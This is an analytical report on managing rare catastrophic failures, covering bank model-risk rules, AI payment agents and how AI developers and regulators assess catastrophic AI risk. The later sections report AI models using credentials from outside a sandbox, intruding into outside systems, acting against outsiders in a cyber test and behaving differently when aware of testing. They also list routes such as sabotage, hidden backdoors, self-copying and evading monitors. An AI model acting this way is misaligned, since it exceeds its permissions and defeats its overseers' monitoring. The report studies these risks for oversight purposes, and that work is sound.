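Banks back-test their value-at-risk models by comparing past predictions with what happened. In the Basel test, a bank counts the days in the last 250 on which its loss exceeded the predicted 99% value at risk. An accurate model should have about 2.5 of these "exceptions". Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where the capital requirement normally rises, and ten or more put it in the red zone, where supervisors presume that the model is faulty.

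If exceptions are independent and each day has probability p of one, the chance of a green result is

P(green) = Σ C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k), for k from 0 to 4

| True share of days with an exception | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as the model claims | 89% | 11% | Less than 0.1% |
| 2% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 4% | 3% | 43% | 54% |

If losses exceed a model's limit twice as often as the model predicts, it still has a 44% chance of passing in the green zone. A stricter test would reject too many accurate models. If the green zone stopped at two exceptions, the faulty model would pass only 12% of the time, but an accurate one would pass only 54%.

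More data would help distinguish accurate models from inaccurate ones. If a test covered 1,000 days and allowed up to 14 exceptions, about 92% of accurate models would pass, but only about 10% of models with twice the claimed exception rate would. However, 1,000 trading days take four years, during which both the bank's investments and the markets are likely to change.

The test also doesn't measure the size of each exception. A loss $1 above the limit counts the same as a loss $1 billion above it. Although the capital requirement now uses expected shortfall, this test still uses value at risk, partly because counting exceptions is easier than checking the average of a few extreme losses. Even 250 days without an exception would rule out only exception rates above about 1.2%, so such a record provides almost no information about a loss expected once in 1,000 days.

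### The US guidance on model risk

For 15 years, US banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7 when checking their models. On April 17, 2026, the country's three main bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

SR 26-2 advises banks to first assess a model's materiality, which depends on the model's purpose and its "exposure". Exposure is how much business relies on the model's output, meaning something like the size of a loan portfolio rather than how often the model is used. A bank may only need to monitor an immaterial model, but a material one needs much more thorough checks.

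Those checks have three main parts. To assess conceptual soundness, the bank examines the model's design, assumptions and data. In outcomes analysis, it compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. Through ongoing monitoring, it checks whether the model's performance deteriorates as products, customers or markets change. People independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made should challenge the results.

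A bank could follow this guidance conscientiously and still miss the fault in the earlier invoice model, which overestimates 10 of every million invoices by $1 million. The model is material because it determines payments. In the design review, a chart of global importance would not show the fault. Outcomes analysis could also miss it, because the fault adds only $10 to the average estimate and a small random sample would probably include no failures.

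SR 26-2 does not call for any tail measure of a model's errors, though nothing in it prevents a bank from using one. Its closest provision is "outlier analysis", which it lists as one possible form of outcomes analysis. This would work well here if the bank compared every estimate with the correct amount and looked at the largest differences. The bank could also report the expected shortfall of the errors. Over the worst 0.1% of invoices, that would be at least $10,000, which is much harder to overlook than $10.

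The guidance is stronger on errors that affect several models at once. It recommends assessing aggregate risk, including the risk that arises when models rely on each other or on the same data, assumptions or methods. If five models take currency codes from the same source, a gap in that source could cause errors in all five. A bank that validated each model separately might not notice this shared risk.

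SR 26-2 is not enforceable. According to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow SR 26-2. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of the law or to unsafe practices.

### What the guidance leaves out

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules without any statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. If a bank used the payments agent, the guidance would therefore cover neither Model B, the most dangerous part of the system, nor the main safeguard, a simple program that blocks batches above $1 million. The bank would have to rely on its general risk management for both.

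The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), from the regulator of national banks, announced that the agencies planned to ask for public comments "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. Such a request is an early step and creates no requirements. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers meanwhile have to sort out many of the problems with AI agents on their own.

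Two Federal Reserve economists have suggested how banks could adapt a familiar formula. The expected loss on a loan is the probability of default, times the share of the money lost after a default, times the amount owed. A $1 million loan with a 2% chance of default and a 40% loss after default has an expected loss of $8,000. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, propose an equivalent for agents:

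expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

For Model B, the blast radius could be the size of the largest batch, and the severity could be the share of that money the company can't recover. If the company recovers nothing, the expected harm from the worst error is one in 10 million × 100% × $50 million, or $5 per request. Limiting batches to $1 million lowers the expected harm to $0.10 per request without changing the failure rate.

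Nagaraj and Lee also prove that detecting irreversible harm or trying to undo it can't substitute for preventing it. Their proof assumes that a review can't intercept the harmful action, and much of the conclusion follows from that assumption. The assumption fits an agent that sends money instantly, but not one that has to wait for approval. The paper is preliminary and represents only its authors' views. Its numbers are illustrative, so a bank can't use them to estimate how likely a harmful action is.

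### What supervisors ask of explanations

SR 26-2 says little about explanations. It suggests interpretability measures or comparison with other models when a bank cannot evaluate the theory behind a model, but does not say which outputs the bank should explain.

The UK's main standard for AI models in banks is SS1/23, a set of model risk principles that the Bank of England's supervisory arm published in 2023. There is no separate rulebook for AI. According to Financial Institutions News, the principles apply to any technology but deliberately include factors relevant to AI, such as how explainable a model is, which banks consider when they judge its complexity. Unlike SR 26-2, the principles do not exclude generative AI, but how to apply them to it is still under discussion. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February meeting at which members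 from banks, technology companies and universities discussed how SS1/23 applies to generative models, their prompts and the systems that retrieve information for them.

Canada's bank supervisor published Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. The guideline explicitly covers AI and machine learning, and includes explainability among the things to consider in managing a model's risk. In November 2025, Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines that also cover generative AI and agents. Firms would assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it, then apply controls, including explainability, in proportion.

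The UK, Canadian and Singaporean approaches all call for closer scrutiny of models whose failure would matter more. The explanation expected therefore depends on severity, but only for the model as a whole, so a bank could explain a very important model's typical outputs in detail without examining its worst errors.

At the consortium's meeting, one member distinguished between explaining a system's overall behaviour and explaining individual decisions. The distinction is important for rare failures. In the invoice example, the fault was not visible in the overall chart but was clear from the SHAP values for a single failing invoice. A supervisor who wanted explanations to help with tail risk could ask banks to explain each model's largest known errors as well as its average behaviour.

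*Managing Explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warns that methods for explaining models, such as SHAP, can be unstable or misleading. It suggests that supervisors could accept some models that are hard to explain if banks manage the risks in other ways. Where banks use such models to calculate capital, supervisors could limit the models to certain kinds of risk or set an output floor, which stops the capital requirement from falling too far below the result of a standard formula. Because a floor limits the damage from a faulty model even if nobody can explain the fault, it is probably a better defence against severe errors than demanding a fuller explanation.

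Supervisors added guidance in 2026. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consulted on 12 "sound practices" for adopting AI, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026). In October, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). The examples focus on consumers, governance and operational resilience, as LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) explains, and are meant to help firms apply existing rules. In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

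### What financial firms do in practice

The best recent evidence comes from a Bank of England and FCA survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of its 196 respondents, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 had deployed AI agents. Firms could report more than one level of autonomy.

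| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, but with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments. Few firms are therefore exposed to a failure like Model B's so far, so the industry has little experience of how often such failures occur.

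Written AI policies are much more common than checks on AI systems. DIGIT reports that 94% of the 105 firms had company-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews. A policy can't reveal a failure that appears only after release. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings that the FCA may crack down on AI failings it found at more than 200 firms, though the number of firms doesn't show how serious the failings were.

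Firms often have limited knowledge of the models they use. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), an earlier edition of the survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood their AI. By 2026, outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered most important, up from 35% two years earlier. Only 24% of firms said they deeply understood suppliers' systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey. Such assurances would not be enough under SR 26-2, which calls for a bank to have a supplier's model validated even if the supplier won't reveal the code or data.

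All these figures come from self-reports by a small sample of firms. They show whether a firm monitors its models, but not whether the monitoring would catch a severe error.

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants said firms' traditional approach to validation could not continue unchanged as generative AI and agents spread. That approach depends on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, which they no longer considered realistic for very complex models.

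### Whether human review prevents catastrophes

Many financial firms rely on a "human in the loop", someone who checks an AI system's output or approves its actions. 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater refuse to let AI make trading decisions on its own. In *AI assistants for human overseers?*, Bowie (2026) describes an industry event where speakers also stressed keeping people involved.

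Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider retaining overall accountability more important than keeping a human in the loop. One member of the UK consortium argued that errors may become hard to detect as AI use grows, and that it may become necessary to monitor a system's individual parts in real time rather than its outputs.

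The payments agent shows why reviewing every request is a weak defence. If employees spent 30 seconds on each of its 10 million requests a year, the work would take about 83,000 hours and occupy roughly 50 people full time. Model B's $50 million error would come up about once a year, so each reviewer would see it about once in 50 years, and few people would stay alert for that long.

Reviewers also need information that the agent did not have. Model B makes its worst error when its list of account numbers is out of date. An employee who checks the payment against the same list may see nothing wrong, and adding a second employee with that list won't help. A reviewer could catch the error by calling the recipient or using a separate, more current list.

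Review works better when it covers a small number of dangerous actions and happens before they take effect. The approval rule for batches above $1 million meets both conditions if such batches are rare. Holding a named manager accountable can't stop a wrong payment by itself, but it gives that manager a reason to set up the rule and make sure the employees who apply it have the right information.

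Agents can also act too quickly for people to step in. Members of the consortium warned that this could undermine circuit breakers, which pause activity automatically, and kill switches, which shut a system down. Some added that a kill switch could cause serious harm if it interrupted payments across the financial system. The payments company would therefore do better to hold back only the large batches and let small payments continue.

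## How AI developers and their regulators judge catastrophic risk

The largest AI developers publish frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards it would then need. They usually describe the remaining risk in words such as "low", without a probability. Regulators do not tell AI developers which share of the worst outcomes to measure or how much money to hold against it, as they do for banks through capital requirements.

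### From threat scenarios to a written judgement

A developer starts with threat scenarios, which describe how a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three. In the first, a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, abuses its access to an important organisation. In the second, AI automates research and development. In the third, AI helps someone make chemical or biological weapons.

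The developer then sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a scenario becomes plausible enough to call for stronger safeguards. Thresholds avoid much of the difficulty with rare events. If a model can't help design a weapon at all, its failure rate in that scenario is zero however many people ask, so a few hard tests can replace billions of ordinary ones. This works only while the model is clearly below the threshold and the tests bring out its full ability.

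In one of Anthropic's biological tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished, within 16 hours, a task involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second biological threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the decision but asks which score would have changed it.

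Once a model passes a threshold, the developer has to test its safeguards, so failure rates matter again, as does coverage. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a coverage failure that the August report disclosed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so the company later had to search the raw transcripts. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 of them as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red teaming.

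A test of the filters themselves could not have revealed this gap. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests wherever it runs, but does not run on 5% of traffic. If dangerous requests are spread evenly across traffic, about 6% get through, compared with 1% in a test of the filter alone.

Finally, the developer writes a judgement of the risk that remains, and senior staff decide whether to release the model.

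### Probability estimates and safety cases

The payments company could also make its own judgement by estimating a probability, for example a 1% chance each year of a $50 million error. It could then compare this estimate with its limit and, at least in principle, with what happens later.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company's main claim might be that no wrong batch above $1 million will leave its accounts. To support it, the company could claim that separate software holds every batch above that amount, citing a check of the code, and that employees reject the wrong ones, citing the planted test batches. A reviewer can challenge each claim, for example by asking whether an employee uses the same outdated account list as the agent.

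A safety case can include probabilities, and must if "safe enough" is defined as a numerical limit. A safety case without them shows what its conclusion depends on, but not how likely that conclusion is to be wrong. A capability threshold establishes less than either kind of safety case, because it only specifies which safeguards a given ability requires.

### Anthropic's risk report of August 2026

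The August report covers the period to July 15 and focuses on two models, Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February, although Anthropic considers the evidence also compatible with "very low".

Anthropic's argument resembles a safety case. It covers eight routes to catastrophe. A model could do deliberately poor work on safety research or sabotage particular projects. It could help future misaligned models by hiding backdoors in code or corrupting training data. It could copy itself to outside computers or run unmonitored inside the company. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

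Anthropic divides misalignment that arises naturally into three kinds and breaks down the risk from each into the chance that it exists, the harm it would do, and the chance that safeguards fail to prevent that harm.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm without safeguards | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
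| Unknown, severe and present only in some situations | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with chance | Low |

These terms are imprecise. Suppose that, for the second kind of misalignment, "very low" means 0.1% to 5% and "somewhat low" means 20% to 45%. The chance that such misalignment exists and gets past the safeguards is then between one in 5,000 and one in 44. A risk manager might accept one in 5,000 but would surely reject one in 44.

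The evidence comes from earlier models, experiments in which Anthropic deliberately trained models to misbehave, tests before release and monitoring of internal use. Much of it depends on the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably could not defeat the company's checks without leaving evidence. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the earlier Mythos Preview, examines some of the abilities this would take, including keeping secrets and reasoning in ways nobody can read.

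If the first claim is wrong, most of the others weaken together. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of it, and puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000 if it is true and one in 50 if it is false:

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0011

The total is about one in 900, and 91% of it comes from the case where the first claim is false. Better evidence about covert capabilities would reduce the total, but more evidence that the model behaves well under observation would hardly change it.

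Anthropic's argument about safeguards relies on repeated attempts making detection more likely. The company expects that a misaligned model would have to try many times to cause most kinds of harm, that monitors would cover many of the attempts, and that staff could respond after detecting one. If each attempt has an independent chance p of detection, the chance of detecting at least one of n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so 30 attempts at 10% each have a 96% chance of exposing the model. A single irreversible act would have only a 10% chance of detection, so Anthropic rightly treats irreversible threats separately. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a capable model might act only where it expects no monitoring. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses a case from Anthropic's report in which agents ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources.

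Anthropic acknowledges several of these weaknesses. It warns that covert capabilities may be stronger and evaluation awareness more common than it believes, and that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Its claim that the eight routes are sufficient is harder to test, since it rests largely on the company's failure to think of others. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is useful for finding mistakes but isn't independent evidence that Claude is trustworthy.

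### What METR accepted and disputed

In October, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review, which the reviewers describe as "relatively lightweight", is based only on an internal version of Anthropic's report. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, they questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

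The review therefore checked Anthropic's argument but did not independently test its models. Reviewers who see only a report can notice a missing step or a weak inference, but they would miss a transcript that the developer overlooked. When Anthropic published the report, it had not yet examined the transcripts of the UK cyber test in which Mythos 5 acted against outsiders. It published its analysis of that incident on October 23, three days after METR's review.

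METR had reached a similar verdict on earlier reports. In March, its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but disputed some of the supporting claims. In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of Anthropic's February argument about automated research. The argument relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

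A correct conclusion can therefore rest on a poor argument. A reader who sees only that an outside reviewer agreed with the rating can't tell whether the argument for it was sound. This matters for the next model, when the outside evidence may be weaker.

For the August report's section on automated research, METR had much more access, including a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July 15.

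| Subject of review | What METR could see | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| February report, automated research | The report and additional non-public material | Risk very low, but the report's evidence was inadequate |
| August report, misalignment | An internal version of the report | Risk low, but the method was questionable |
| August report, automated research | A private version and extensive internal data | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed the warning threshold |

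### The "low" rating for Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 as low. In one test, the company put models in a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment, and deliberately left gaps in it. According to Help Net Security, a news site, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

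The fall from 39% is a real improvement on the test. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to be meaningful, because reliably distinguishing these rates would take more than 100,000 scenarios per model. But even a precise rate would not justify rating the risk as low. Anthropic also rated the risk from Mythos 5 as low in August, although that model crossed the boundary about 12 times as often.

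The sandbox test doesn't measure how often agents encounter such gaps in real work or how often crossing the boundary leads to a catastrophe, and an assessor needs both to estimate the risk. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million long tasks a year and meet a similar gap in one task in 10,000. At a rate of 3.1%, they would cross the boundary about three times a year. To keep the yearly chance of catastrophe below one in 1,000, no more than about one crossing in 3,100 could end in catastrophe. If agents met a gap in one task in 100, the limit would be about one crossing in 310,000.

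A model's awareness that it is being tested makes the rate even harder to interpret. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to examine transcripts from its automated audit. The tools linked this awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

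A model can also misbehave less often and still pose more risk. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* points out that in April Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but rated its overall risk higher than that of earlier models. A more capable model can do more harm when it fails, and people give it more access.

The rating therefore depends on the whole argument about capabilities, monitoring and severity. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the rating, but describes the developer's decisions about such categories as "a function of vibes", meaning that staff gather a lot of data and then make an intuitive judgement.

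### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, tracks models' biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement abilities. A model rated "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one rated "Critical" could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical one also requires them during development. An internal advisory group reviews reports on the model's abilities and safeguards, then advises OpenAI's leadership, who decide.

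OpenAI has since given GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra a Critical rating for cybersecurity. AISI reported in December 2026 that its own tests support the rating.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment. The company runs early-warning tests meant to identify models approaching these levels. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing it and, for some levels, before large internal deployments. This procedure is closer to a safety case than OpenAI's is, but neither framework sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

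OpenAI measures rates of ordinary misbehaviour by replaying ChatGPT conversations, but this method doesn't capture events as rare as those OpenAI's framework covers.

METR, an outside assessor, has also compared developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The assessment covered one scenario, in which AI agents inside a company start to operate without its permission. With a common scenario, an assessor can ask every company for the same evidence, which is difficult when each company writes its own thresholds.

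### What regulators can demand

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* comes closest to requiring a risk estimate. It is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories must analyse at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they gather information, test the model, work out scenarios, and estimate the probability and severity of harm.

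Under the Code, developers can express the estimate as a number, a score such as "moderate", or a combination of likelihood and impact, such as an unlikely event with a high impact. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, normally by defining measurable tiers of capability. At least one tier must be above what the model can do, and developers must leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and for changes after release. But developers choose the tiers themselves, so two companies could reach different conclusions about the same model.

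Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate is important because the Commission can choose tests that the developer did not.

California's SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, test safeguards, use outside evaluators and manage risks from their internal use of models. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. A developer can choose a weak threshold, but it faces a fine of up to $1 million if it breaks its own framework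 or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. New York's similar duties begin in January 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Both states also require the incident reports described earlier.

The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027. Until those standards exist, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, but not whether the rules are strict enough.

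| Rule | Failure rate | Scenario | Test | Published process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | An estimate of probability, but words are enough | Required | Required | Summaries where necessary |
| European Commission's powers | No maximum | None set | The Commission can run its own | Not the purpose |
| California and New York laws | Not required | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Required |
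| White House accord | None announced | None announced | Outside audit | Standards for internal controls still due |

All of these rules apply to AI developers, not to a company that only uses a model to handle payments. Such a company can turn to voluntary guidance, such as the ten principles for managing agents in the companion report to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). They include giving an agent as little access as possible and making sure it can be interrupted. These are design requirements, like the limit on batches.

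### Criticisms of the current approach

The most common complaint is that thresholds are vague, and the clearest example is the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's threshold concerns a doubling of the pace of progress from its pace before AI assistance. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate is too uncertain to show whether the pace has doubled.

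*AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. The material it published with Mythos 5.2 on November 9 did not treat the threshold as met, and Mowshowitz objected. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It had also revised its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons before the August report.

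Developers reply that there is no agreed method for measuring such risks and that rigid rules would soon be out of date. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The need for flexibility is a fair reason to revise a badly defined threshold, but it does not justify reporting only the new one. A developer that changes a threshold could state whether its current models would have crossed the old one, which would make it much easier to notice if the change had let a model pass.

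Critics also object that developers judge themselves. Calvin cited a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that Claude's intrusions into outside systems were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, not misaligned goals. The company later retreated from that position, and Amodei has accepted that it could have handled the matter better. But outsiders can't easily make these judgments instead, because the developer knows most about how it trained and monitored the model. Amodei also points to costly safety measures, such as strict biological safeguards and a delay to Mythos. These are evidence that the company takes safety seriously, though it could still misjudge a risk.

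Redactions make independent checks less useful to the public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

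The security argument is strong here because publishing a way to speed up AI research could increase the risk that the assessment is meant to measure. Bank supervisors handle a similar conflict by examining confidential data. Unlike the developer, though, a bank can't veto its supervisor's findings. An auditor who had full access and didn't need the developer's approval would solve much of the problem without publishing secrets. The developer could also state in advance which test result would raise each rating from "low" to the next level, since that would reveal very little about how it trains its models.
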